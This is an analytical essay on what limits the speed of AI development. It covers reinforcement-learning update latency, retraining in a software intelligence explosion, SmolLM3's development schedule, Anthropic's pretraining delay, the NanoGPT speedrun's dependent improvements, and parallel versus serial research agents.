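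Suppose each answer is 50,000 tokens long and the model writes 100 tokens per second. Each answer then takes 500 seconds, so 2,000 updates that each wait for new answers take at least 11.6 days. More machines can write more answers at once, but they can't finish any single answer sooner. If the model has 100 blocks and each multiplication takes the 9 microseconds assumed above, a token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, and the 2,000 updates take at least two days. Some tasks also require waiting for something else, such as a program to run. If each task takes an hour, 2,000 updates take at least 83 days.

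Training on more answers per update can reduce the number of updates needed. Larger batches are more useful when gradients are noisier, and McCandlish and colleagues expected reinforcement learning gradients to be especially noisy when rewards are rare or tasks are long. In Dota 2, they measured a noise scale of at least 10 million observations for five-on-five games, higher than for one-on-one games. These results come from game-playing systems in 2018, so they are weak evidence about the right batch size for a language model.

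A laboratory can also reduce waiting by having the model write new answers while an update is in progress, much as asynchronous tuning starts new trials before earlier ones finish. Some answers then come from an older version of the model, which can make them less useful for the next update.

### Retraining in a self-improvement loop

Run length also matters for forecasts of rapid self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation helps design a better one. A common objection to these forecasts is that developers must train each new generation from scratch, which takes months. Tom Davidson examined this objection in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a rough research note that considers only software progress.

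Davidson measures acceleration by how many times the efficiency of AI software has to double before the pace of progress doubles. Without retraining, the rough estimate is five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. With retraining, each generation takes two steps, improving the software and training the new model, and both have to become twice as fast. Five doublings halve the time for the first step. A sixth lets developers train an equally capable model with half the computing, which halves the time for the second. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would be enough without retraining, retraining raises the number to two.

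Davidson also built a numerical model in which the delays are longer. In it, AI takes over the research just after a training run of 10^29 FLOP that lasted 100 days. From then on, half of that run's computing power goes to research and half to further training. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinite software efficiency, which real software would never reach.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, first run 100 days | Months with retraining, first run 30 days |
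|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The 20% estimate assumes that training runs become shorter as progress speeds up. In the numerical model, AI takes over suddenly while runs are still long, so retraining has a much larger effect. New training in that model also adds to what the existing model has learned. If each generation had to start from scratch, the loop would probably take longer.

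If Epoch AI's trend has continued to the end of 2026, the first run would take about seven to eight months, longer than Davidson assumes. But the longest worthwhile run, 1/g, gets shorter as progress speeds up. Davidson's numerical model starts with software efficiency doubling roughly every month, which makes 1/g only about six weeks. A laboratory that expected such rapid progress would have a good reason to shorten its runs beforehand. The column for 100 days therefore fits a laboratory that had not foreseen the acceleration.

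The argument also depends on laboratories continuing to shorten their runs. Davidson notes that retraining could slow the loop much more if laboratories cannot parallelise training enough. A run of 10^29 FLOP in 100 days is already several times larger than H100 clusters could handle efficiently in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main scenario. If better networks removed this bottleneck, only the latency limit would remain. Each time a laboratory halved both the computing and the length of the run, the largest possible run would shrink to a quarter, so the remaining margin would halve. With 100 blocks and 4 million tokens per update, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas allow about five halvings at good efficiency, to a run of about three days. The absolute minimum is about nine hours. Five halvings would be enough for progress to become 32 times faster, so these limits would matter only late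 in the loop.

Reinforcement learning could become the bottleneck much earlier. Suppose that 20 of the 100 days are spent waiting for long answers and slow tasks, and that this wait cannot be shortened. Even if the rest took no time, the run would last 20 days, so it could be halved only about twice. To shorten it further, the laboratory would need faster chips, shorter tasks or methods that learn from fewer updates.

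Some improvements, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running an existing model, don't require a new training run. Davidson's retraining model doesn't include these improvements, which could let research keep accelerating while the next model trains.

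## The order of work in building a language model

A training run is usually the longest step in building a language model, but developers have to make many decisions before it starts and do more work after it ends. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), by Hugging Face, a company that publishes open AI models and datasets, describes this process in unusual detail for SmolLM3, a multilingual model with three billion parameters that is small enough to run on a phone. The team trained it on 11 trillion tokens and had roughly three months for the whole project.

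### The stages of SmolLM3

The team's first rule was to check, before training anything, that its tests reproduced the published scores of existing models, because a faulty test could skew every later decision. The team also needed a baseline design that already worked. It then compared possible changes with this baseline in small training runs.

In the usual comparison, the team trained a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight H100 processors, or about 300 GPU-hours. For some decisions, the team trained the full three-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the final amount. At the speed of the main run, each of these comparisons would have taken about 2,500 GPU-hours. The small model couldn't replace the larger one entirely, because the team left it out of some tests of mathematics, programming and long documents.

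The playbook gives the computing for each stage up to the end of the main run.

| Stage | Processors | Days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons before the main run | 192 | 15 | 69,120 |
| Comparisons during training | 192 | 10 | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 384, then 192 | 3 + 4 | 46,080 |
| Main run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 |

The team ran more than 100 comparisons, which used 26% of the 437,760 GPU-hours. The restart and debugging used another 11%. The playbook's text gives 20 days for the first set of comparisons, but the GPU-hours match the 15 days in its table.

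The restart came after the main run had processed a trillion tokens. At the speed of the final run, a trillion tokens take about 2.7 days, so the three days on 384 processors were probably spent on the abandoned run, and the four days on 192 processors on the search for the fault. Hugging Face attributes the restart to an unexpected scaling issue. The most likely cause is a bug, mentioned elsewhere in the playbook, in tensor parallelism, the method of splitting a model's matrix multiplications among several chips. Tunstall, who co-wrote the playbook, says in his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that the bug "quietly sabotages a run for days".

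More small comparisons would not have exposed this kind of bug. The one-billion-parameter model fits on a single chip, so its standard configuration didn't use tensor parallelism. A short rehearsal with the full model and the final arrangement of chips might have revealed the problem, if the team had known what scores to expect.

After the main run, the team trained the model further to follow instructions. According to a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes experiment-tracking software, they trained it on 1.8 billion tokens of instructions and answers, then adjusted it to prefer better answers, and finally merged the result with an earlier version to preserve its performance on long documents. These steps had to happen in order, but the team could have prepared some of the instruction data during the main run, because another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote it.

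### The critical path

The next table puts the stages in order. The slack is an estimate, as is the division of the restart into two steps.

| Stage | Waits for | Days | What could run in parallel | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the tests and baseline | nothing | not published | different tests | none |
| First comparisons | tests and baseline | 15 | 24 small comparisons at a time | none |
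| Fix the design | first comparisons | not published | little | none |
| Abandoned run | design | about 3 | examples within each update | none |
| Find the fault | poor results | about 4 | tests of different explanations | none |
| Main run | corrected code | 30 | examples within each update | none |
| Comparisons during training | design | 10 | 24 small comparisons at a time | about 17 days |
| Prepare instruction data | nothing in the main run | not published | different kinds of data | up to several weeks |
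| Later training | main run and instruction data | not published | alternative recipes | none |
| Final evaluation | later training | not published | all tests | none |

The figure of 17 days is correct if the team did not need the results until day 27, when the last tenth of the main run began. In that case, the stages with published durations take 15 + 3 + 4 + 30 = 52 days in sequence, or 57 if the first comparisons took 20. That leaves about five weeks of a three-month project for everything else. Running the second set of comparisons alongside the main run saved ten days.

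This chain is the longest for the machines the team had, and more machines could have shortened most of it. The main run used 2.3 million tokens per update, so it needed about 4.8 million updates, each taking 0.54 seconds. Merrill and colleagues' OLMo models eventually reached a limit of 16.8 million tokens per update. If SmolLM3 could have used that many throughout, about 2,800 processors could have finished the run in four days. The true minimum would be somewhat longer, because the limit is lower early in training.

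The 15 days of comparisons also took that long mostly because of limited equipment. Each round took a day and a half, so there was time for about ten rounds in which each comparison depended on the one before. On 64 processors instead of eight, a round might have taken only five hours. The abandoned run, by contrast, wasted a week because the fault went unnoticed until the model had trained for almost three days, and more machines would have helped only by reaching that point sooner.

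### Testing one change at a time

Hugging Face advises changing only one thing in each comparison. If a team changes several things at once and the score improves, it can't tell which change was responsible. Testing changes one at a time also helps when something goes wrong in the main run, because the team can concentrate on the parts it hasn't tested.

The comparisons can still run in parallel under this rule. The team chose the model's attention mechanism, which lets it draw on earlier words in a text, by comparing six versions that store different amounts of data about those words. Storing less saves memory when people use the model. The two versions that stored the least did clearly worse, and the others scored about the same. None of the six depended on another's result, so 48 processors could have trained them all in a day and a half.

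Changing exactly one thing can be impossible, however. A language model has to turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into tokens, and the baseline used a single table for both jobs. Using two tables raised the number of parameters from 1.2 to 1.46 billion, so any improvement might have come from the model's larger size. The team therefore also trained a version with two tables and 12 layers instead of 16, which kept the total at 1.2 billion. This version did worse than the baseline, while the larger one only matched it on nearly every test. The comparison settled whether to use two tables, but it required changing the number of layers as well.

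Two common ways to test a series of changes are to compare every change with the same baseline, or to adopt each successful change and compare the next one with the improved model. The playbook generally recommends the second method, though its architecture comparisons used the same baseline throughout. An invented example illustrates the difference with ten possible changes and runs that each take a day and a half and 300 GPU-hours.

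| Plan | Runs | Rounds | Days with enough machines | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each change with a fixed baseline | 11 | 1 | 1.5 | 3,300 |
| Compare each change with the best model so far | 11 | 10 | 15 | 3,300 |
| Test each change alone, then combine the winners and leave out each in turn | up to 22 | 2 | 3 | 6,600 |
| Test every combination | 1,024 | 1 | 1.5 | 307,000 |

The first plan is best if the benefits are separable, but it can mislead if they overlap. For example, two changes that correct the same weakness might each raise a score by 0.3 alone, but by only 0.3 together. The second plan would reveal this when the second change added nothing. The third plan, which Hugging Face suggests for teams with enough computing power, would also reveal it and needs only two rounds.

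None of these three plans can find two changes that help only when combined. Suppose a new design lowers the score by 0.2 at the old learning rate, a higher learning rate lowers it by 0.3 with the old design, and the two together raise it by 0.5. A team that tests them separately will reject both. Testing all 45 pairs of ten changes would take 13,500 GPU-hours, about 3% of SmolLM3's total. But testing all 435 pairs of 30 changes would take 130,500 GPU-hours, more than all of the project's comparisons. Testing every combination of even ten changes would take more GPU-hours than the main run.

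One-at-a-time comparisons also use each run inefficiently. If every score has a measurement variance of σ², the difference between a changed model and the baseline has a variance of 2σ². In a balanced design of 12 runs, each change is present in six runs and absent from the other six, in a different pattern for each change. The estimated benefit of a change is the difference between two averages of six, which has a variance of σ²/6 + σ²/6 = σ²/3. One extra run therefore reduces the variance to a sixth. However, a single change that makes training fail would spoil half the runs, and interactions between changes could distort the estimates. Teams that expect many of their changes to fail have good reason to test them separately first.

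Sometimes the benefit of a change appears only at a later stage. The team tested a rule that stops a model from using text in unrelated documents that share a training sequence. The rule made almost no difference in the small comparison, but they adopted it because it speeds up training on long sequences, and they planned to extend SmolLM3 from sequences of 4,000 tokens to 64,000. They had struggled to make such an extension at the end of training their previous model, SmolLM2, so this time they prepared for it from the beginning. They learned to do this only by going through the whole SmolLM2 project, and even many small comparisons during its design might not have revealed the problem.

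### Larger models and the time between generations

The number of updates in the main run varies greatly between projects. The playbook gives enough data to calculate it for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and for Kimi K2, a much larger Chinese model that uses 32 billion of its one trillion parameters for each token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per update | Updates |
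|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 2.3 million | 4.8 million |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7 billion | 5 trillion | 4.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 67 million | 230,000 |

Kimi K2, the largest model, has the shortest chain of updates, although each update takes far more computation. Its developers also had to use smaller models to choose its design. They ran some of their comparisons on a model that uses 0.5 billion parameters per token, a sixty-fourth as many as Kimi K2, while SmolLM3's usual test model was a third of the final size. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can be ruled out for a large one, but a change that helps needs a longer test. The less a test model resembles the final one, the more likely problems are to first appear in the main run, where they are hardest to work around.

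Hugging Face considers the speed of these cycles the main difference between successful teams and others, and recommends building a new model every two or three months. Leading laboratories publish little about their own schedules. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) guesses that five to six months separated two of OpenAI's pretrained models in 2026, and cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. If both figures are right and the runs didn't overlap, OpenAI had one to three months between the runs for other work.

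These runs may be longer than they need to be. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used at most 10^26 FLOP, including later training. That limit is about 500 times the compute used in SmolLM3's main run. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main scenario, a run of 10^26 FLOP could finish efficiently in about a week, and one ten times larger in three weeks, given enough H100 chips. At that size, the length of a run probably depends more on how many chips a laboratory can spare than on the chain of updates.

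### A six-week delay

In late 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, a step that normally seems critical. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company delayed it by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its own security and the model's alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects from teams that worked on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers should slow down enough to manage the risks of AI.

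In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). In a fixed graph of steps, the model's estimate would mean that the pretraining run had about 39 or 40 days of slack.

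Lifland's main reason is that research continues during the delay, so the team can use the better methods it has found when the run starts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make the same point about a proposed limit on pretraining. Unused improvements would accumulate, and a company that later abandoned the limit could catch up quickly. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, prefers not to delay training for the same reason.

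OpenAI's recent history may be an example. In a post, gw suggests that the company failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then applied two years of research at once in a model from about March 2026, which helped produce a sudden improvement. The post presents this as the simplest explanation, not an established one.

If the later run catches up fully, the lasting cost is the help that the new model would have given researchers during the six weeks. Suppose it would have made research faster by a fraction x. A delay of D days then costs D·x days of work at the old speed, which takes

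D·x/(1 + x)

days to make up once the model is available. With D = 42, a delay of two to three days corresponds to a model that speeds up research by 5% to 8%. A model that sped it up by 20% would give a delay of seven days, and one that sped it up by 50% would give 14. This is a simplification of the group's model, but it shows which assumption matters most. The estimate is reasonable if each new model adds a little to the speed of research, and much too low if the next one would add a lot.

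By the same reasoning, the group expects a shorter but recurring delay to matter more than the six-week delay, which happens only once. Anthropic has also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research, which slows work on that model's successors. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a rapid acceleration of AI research would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

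The delay could matter even less than the estimate suggests. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn them into AI that matches the best human researchers. In that case, pretraining would not be on the critical path, and Anthropic could use the idle machines for later training. A commenter on the post by StanislavKrym asked whether the company might have spent those weeks on later training anyway, as part of its normal cycle. Anthropic could also recover the time by using more chips. Using 1.7 times as many would shorten a 100-day run to 58 days, making up the whole six weeks.

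Moving staff has the opposite effect. The estimate of two to three days assumes that research does not stop, but moving more than 100 people to other projects will probably slow it down, at least in the areas they left.

The estimate is also a median, so it does not reflect a small chance of a much longer delay. Catching up with the trend does not help if the postponed model would have been the first with dangerous capabilities. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of algorithmic progress, six weeks of research reduce the computing needed for a given result by about 12%. A 100-day run postponed by six weeks could then reach the planned level in 88 days, but it would still finish 30 days late. If there were a 10% chance of a 30-day delay and the delay were otherwise two and a half days, the average would be about five days, while the median would still be two and a half.

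## The NanoGPT speedrun as a record of dependent improvements

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have published the code behind each record, revealing the order in which they found improvements and which ones depended on others. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rarely share this information.

In the speedrun described in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants race to train a language model on eight H100 processors until its loss, the average error in predicting the next token of a sample of web text, is at most 3.28. The starting point was Andrej Karpathy's 45-minute reproduction of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. Contestants may change almost anything except the text. Results vary by chance, so contestants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that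 the average loss meets the target.

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In April 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the records by where each idea came from. The speedup amounts to about five doublings, and the last column shows how many came from each of the three origins.

| Origin | Meaning | Combined speedup | Doublings |
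|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Direct use of an existing technique or software library | 6.7 times | 2.7 |
| Adapted | Existing work with significant changes | 3.0 times | 1.6 |
| Invented | The core idea came from the contest | 1.6 times | 0.7 |

METR also graded the ideas by depth. Shallow and moderate ones, such as upgrading a library or adjusting a schedule, produced a 21-fold speedup, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for the deeper ones. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later records. Many of the imported ideas existed before the contest began, so contestants could have tried them all in the first few weeks.

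The time has fallen much further since then. One submission with at least six changes cut it from 67.6 seconds to 39.9. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) described a method that cut it to 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the original. The machine's CPUs had been mostly idle, so Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This record reduced the time by 83%, slightly more than all the others since January 2025 combined.

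### What the records had to wait for

The table below lists six early records and what each one depended on. The last column is inferred from the descriptions of the changes, not from tests.

| Record | Change | Minutes, before and after | What it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, October 2024 | Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) | 31.4 → 24.9 | Outside research, but no earlier record |
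| 5, October 2024 | Four small changes to the model's design | 22.3 → 15.2 | Probably nothing beyond the original code |
| 6, October 2024 | Sharing Muon's extra computation among the eight processors | 15.2 → 13.1 | Record 3 |
| 12, November 2024 | FlexAttention, a tool for writing fast versions of attention | 7.2 → 5.03 | New outside software |
| 13, November 2024 | Letting the model look further back in the text as training proceeds | 5.03 → 4.66 | In practice, record 12 |
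| 18, January 2025 | Lowering a cap on the model's raw scores from 30 to 15 | 3.57 → 3.40 | Record 9, which introduced the cap |

Muon came partly from an earlier speed contest in image recognition and partly from a draft paper in which Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested its central calculation. Muon could have replaced the optimizer in the original code. Contestants adopted FlexAttention about three months after its release in August 2024, so the release date explains only part of the delay. Record 18 depended on record 9, but a contestant who had tested several caps at once in November might have found the better value eight weeks earlier.

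The first 21 records contain 20 improvements, and the longest obvious chain of dependent ones has four steps. It concerns value embeddings, which are extra tables of learned numbers that feed into attention. Record 14 introduced them, and records 15, 16 and 17 each rearranged or thinned them out.

The contest's format makes the list of records look more sequential than the underlying improvements are. A submission counts only if it beats the current record, so contestants start from the latest code. If two people find unrelated improvements in the same week, the second to submit has to add theirs to the first, and the list shows two steps in a row. The 77 records include the starting code, which leaves 76 steps with an average saving of 4.4% each. Some steps contain several discoveries. Record 20, for example, combined five changes and credited six people.

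Contestants also reversed some decisions. Record 8 cut the time by 10% by giving the model two token tables instead of one, a change SmolLM3's developers also tried. Much later, a submission saved 2.5% by going back to a single table. Soon after, contestants began with one table and split it for the last third of training. The best choice clearly depended on the rest of the code, but it is harder to tell whether anyone could have gone straight to the final arrangement.

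The pace of the contest depended heavily on who was taking part. The record time stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by 20% in three months. Most of the new ideas came from one person working in their spare time, who describes them in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Nothing suggests that these ideas required a discovery that was missing in the first half of the year.

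A few of them did need earlier results. The same contributor studied how the trained model predicted an odd web address the second time it appeared, which led to a wider attention window at the end of training. Another contestant removed one of the model's layers after an experiment showed that it mattered least of its kind. Both contestants needed a working model to examine, though not necessarily the latest one.

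### A test for separable improvements

Phil Trammell, an economist whose growth model includes a limit on how far researchers can divide up their work, has proposed using the speedrun's history to measure these dependencies. Researchers could have found separable improvements at the same time, but they probably had to find improvements that strongly reinforce one another in sequence.

For two changes, A and B, the test needs four training times: T₀ for the original code, T_A and T_B for each change alone, and T_AB for both together. If each change reduces the time by the same percentage whether or not the other is present, then

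R = T₀ · T_AB / (T_A · T_B)

equals 1. A value below 1 means that the changes reinforce each other, and a value above 1 means that their benefits overlap. In the invented example below, the original code takes 1,000 seconds and A alone reduces this to 800.

| Case | B alone, seconds | Both, seconds | R | Would testing A and B separately, in one round, find both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | 900 | 720 | 1.00 | Yes |
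| Overlapping | 900 | 790 | 1.10 | Yes, but B adds little |
| Reinforcing | 900 | 600 | 0.83 | Yes |
| B works only with A | 1,020 | 600 | 0.74 | No, B looks harmful |

The contest's history usually includes only three of the four times, because nobody had a reason to run B on the old code. The list of records would be identical in the last two cases (1,000, 800, 600), even though a laboratory could have found both changes in one round in the third case but not in the fourth. Reinforcement alone therefore doesn't prove that the changes had to be found one after the other. It also matters whether B helps on its own, and even if it doesn't, a laboratory could find the combination by testing pairs.

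The ratio can mislead when a change saves a fixed amount of time. One data-loading improvement saved about 1.5 seconds. If that was a fixed cost at the start of each run, the saving is 1% of a run lasting two and a half minutes but only 0.06% of the original 45 minutes. R would then be slightly below 1 for this change and any other that shortened the rest of the run, even though the data-loading improvement did not depend on the other change.

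The test would take a manageable amount of compute. A run of the original code takes 45 minutes on eight processors, or 6 GPU-hours, so trying each of the 76 steps alone would take about 456 GPU-hours, and trying all 2,850 pairs would take about 17,000. Small effects would need several runs each, and someone would have to rewrite the later changes to work with the original code. This is impossible for some steps, such as dividing Muon's computation among processors, because the original code doesn't use Muon.

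A bigger difficulty is that contestants publish only what improved the code at the time. An idea that would have helped the original program but overlaps with an improvement already adopted never becomes a record. The test would therefore tend to overstate reinforcement and understate overlap. The records also omit failed experiments. The contributor behind many of the 2025 records recommends having 20 bad ideas to get a good one. At that rate, 76 improvements would represent about 1,600 experiments, and many of the failures could have run in parallel.

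### Removing changes from a finished model

An easier experiment is to start from a modern design and remove the improvements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried this with small transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They reversed four changes made since 2017, such as a newer way of encoding word positions, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Multiplying the individual effects predicted a combined gain of 3.55 times, but the actual gain was 1.33 times.

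Gundlach and colleagues measured most of the effects by removing a part from a finished model, so this result, which they call sub-multiplicative, points to reinforcement between the changes rather than overlap. Suppose that removing A doubles the compute needed for training, removing B also doubles it, and removing both multiplies it by only 2.5. Adding A to the old model then gives a gain of 2.5/2 = 1.25, while adding A to a model that already has B gives a gain of 2, so each change helps more when the other is present. This reading fits their own analogy that a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it.

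The measured strength of the reinforcement depends on the method. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. Using individual training runs, Gundlach and colleagues get 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. They also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM and found a gain of 7.9 times instead of the predicted 21.7. This comparison adds little independent evidence because it includes the same four changes, which account for almost all of the discrepancy.

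The opposite can happen when people or programs keep adding changes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which AI agents worked on another track of the contest, where only the optimizer and related settings may change and the goal is to use as few updates as possible. The agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. The team then had one agent's final design stripped down by leaving out one component at a time and retuning some settings. This reduced the number of updates by about 20, or 0.7%, because some of the components were harmful.

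### Agents that retrace the records

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, June 2025) turned the first 21 records into 19 tasks for testing AI agents, leaving out one that consisted only of a software upgrade. In each task, an agent received the code for one record and had 20 attempts to match the speed of the next.

Without a description of the change, the agents recovered less than 20% of the human speedup on average. With pseudocode, a simplified outline of the program, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40%, and it made little difference whether its 20 attempts were independent or built on one another. When the agent had three kinds of description at once, the best sequential search recovered 46%, while independent attempts recovered only 24%.

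Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini continue from its own code instead of the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second (compared with about 60% when it started from the human code) and none of the third. An agent that has to build on its own work must therefore be much more reliable at each step than one that starts from a correct version every time.

These agents are now far out of date. Between late 2025 and early 2026, AI agents shared credit with people for four official records. METR judged all four ideas shallow or moderate, but found them similar to recent human contributions. One of the agents found that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, an error that people had missed for months. METR could not determine how much human guidance or computing the agents had needed, or how often they had failed. Wang (2026) reports that an automated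 system from the company Recursive lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.3 seconds in June 2026, although Brunborg's list has no entry with that time.

Prime Intellect's two agents ran about 10,000 experiments in May 2026, using roughly 14,000 GPU-hours. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 updates, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. Both drew heavily on ideas that people had published, and when the team required every idea to be new, neither improved on the baseline. One agent tested a variant of Muon and, 74 hours later, tested a close relative that applies a similar step earlier in the calculation. The second test did not technically depend on the first, so it could have run three days earlier.

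The human record on this track had fallen to 2,600 updates by the time of Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 18 models. Anthropic's Fable 5 started from a baseline of 3,290 updates and reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. It had closed 41% of the gap after one day, and took 8.7 days and 811 experiments to reach 2,726.

### From small models to large ones

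Some of the contest's discoveries are useful outside it. The developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted Muon. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy credits the speedrun with many of the improvements in nanochat, his project for training small chatbots cheaply.

The benefits may shrink in larger models, however. Jordan enlarged the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. This cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, whereas on the small model the same code was nearly four times as fast as the original. The two comparisons use different measures of success, so the difference is only suggestive. Brunborg's hints may also help less in larger models that train for longer, since these can memorise more of the common phrases themselves.

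The contest can also miss improvements that help only at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the amount of training computation that the trend among notable models gives for 2023, they estimate that better algorithms had made training 3,360 times more efficient. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from two changes that help more as computation grows: the move to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The total is very uncertain. It ranges from 485 to about 36,000 when the difference in how transformers and LSTMs scale is varied by 25% in either direction.

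An improvement of this kind may look useless in a small experiment, and researchers can't recognise it until they have enough compute for a larger one. Running more small experiments at once would not help them find it sooner, but running a few large ones on the same machines might.

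## Research agents that run experiments one at a time or many at once

AI agents that run their own experiments, like human researchers, can wait for each result before choosing the next experiment or start many at once. In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a single agent works on a short program that trains a small language model on one graphics processor. The agent changes the program, trains the model for five minutes and measures the model's error on new text in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte. It keeps the change if the error has fallen; otherwise, it goes back to the previous version and tries something else. It completes about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

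In two days, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11% (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). Some critics objected that companies had used automated tuning for years. Karpathy replied that older methods were far weaker, because this agent can write any code, search the internet and learn from its earlier experiments. Its options are therefore not fixed in advance, unlike those in a bandit problem.

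### Why the loop is serial

The agent runs only one experiment per round. It makes each change to the latest accepted version of the program, so it can't start the next experiment until it knows whether to keep the previous change.

Of the 700 experiments, 680 failed and left the program unchanged, so on average it changed only once every 35 experiments. An experiment that followed a failure started from the same version of the program as the failed one, and the two could have run at the same time if the agent had already thought of the second.

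Suppose that each experiment has a 1 in 35 chance of success, whatever the agent has tried before, and that the agent keeps at most one change per round. With K processors, the chance that a round produces an improvement is

1 − (34/35)^K.

With 16 processors, the chance that a round finds an improvement is 0.37, so an improvement takes 2.7 rounds on average instead of 35, a speedup of 13. With 100 processors the speedup is 33, and it can never exceed 35. A search that mostly fails is therefore easy to run in parallel, as long as the agent learns nothing from the failures. If the agent can learn from them which parts of the program are worth changing, a large round chosen in advance will contain more bad ideas than the same number of experiments run in sequence.

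Karpathy designed the loop for one agent on a single path, but wants the next version to have many agents working together asynchronously, like a research community instead of a single PhD student.

### The same loop with 16 processors

In *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), the software company SkyPilot gave one agent 16 processors for eight hours. The agent managed them with SkyPilot's own tool, which the post promotes. It submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results, or roughly 90 an hour, compared with about 10 on a single processor. The agent usually ran 10 to 13 experiments at a time, so the 700 results correspond to about 60 rounds.

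| Experiments | What the agent mainly tested | Lowest error by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The original program | 1.003 |
| 1–200 | Training batch size, optimizer settings and other hyperparameters | 0.981 |
| 200–420 | Wider models | 0.977 |
| 420–560 | Settings for the wider model | 0.975 |
| 560–700 | Settings of the Muon optimizer | 0.974 |
| 700–910 | Combinations of the remaining settings | almost no change |

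With more processors, the agent also searched differently. It could test all 12 combinations of three values of one setting and four of another in a single five-minute round, instead of trying one change at a time. Such a grid can find settings that help only in combination. A sequential agent could run the same grid, but it would take more than an hour. The parallel agent also compared six model widths at once. SkyPilot suggests that a sequential agent might have tried one slightly wider model, seen no benefit and given up.

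SkyPilot reports that the parallel agent reached its best result nine times faster than a sequential one, in about 8 hours instead of 72. But the company only simulated the sequential run, and the ninefold speedup equals the ratio of their experiment rates, 90 an hour to 10. SkyPilot therefore seems to have assumed that a sequential agent would need as many experiments, although it could learn from each result before choosing the next.

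An actual sequential run needed far fewer experiments. In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) ran Karpathy's loop with a single agent, which lowered the error from 0.998 to 0.9773 in 83 experiments. At ten an hour, that would take 8.3 hours. SkyPilot's agent needed about 420 experiments, or 3.7 hours at its average pace, to reach a similar error. It needed about 200, or 1.8 hours, to lower its own starting error by a similar amount. By this comparison, 16 processors made the search between two and five times faster. The estimate is rough because each figure comes from a single run and the setups differed.

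A speedup of this size is plausible early in a search, when many changes help. The single agent kept 15 of its 83 changes. With that success rate instead of 1 in 35, the same calculation gives a speedup of only about five for 16 processors. Extra processors should help more later, when improvements are rare.

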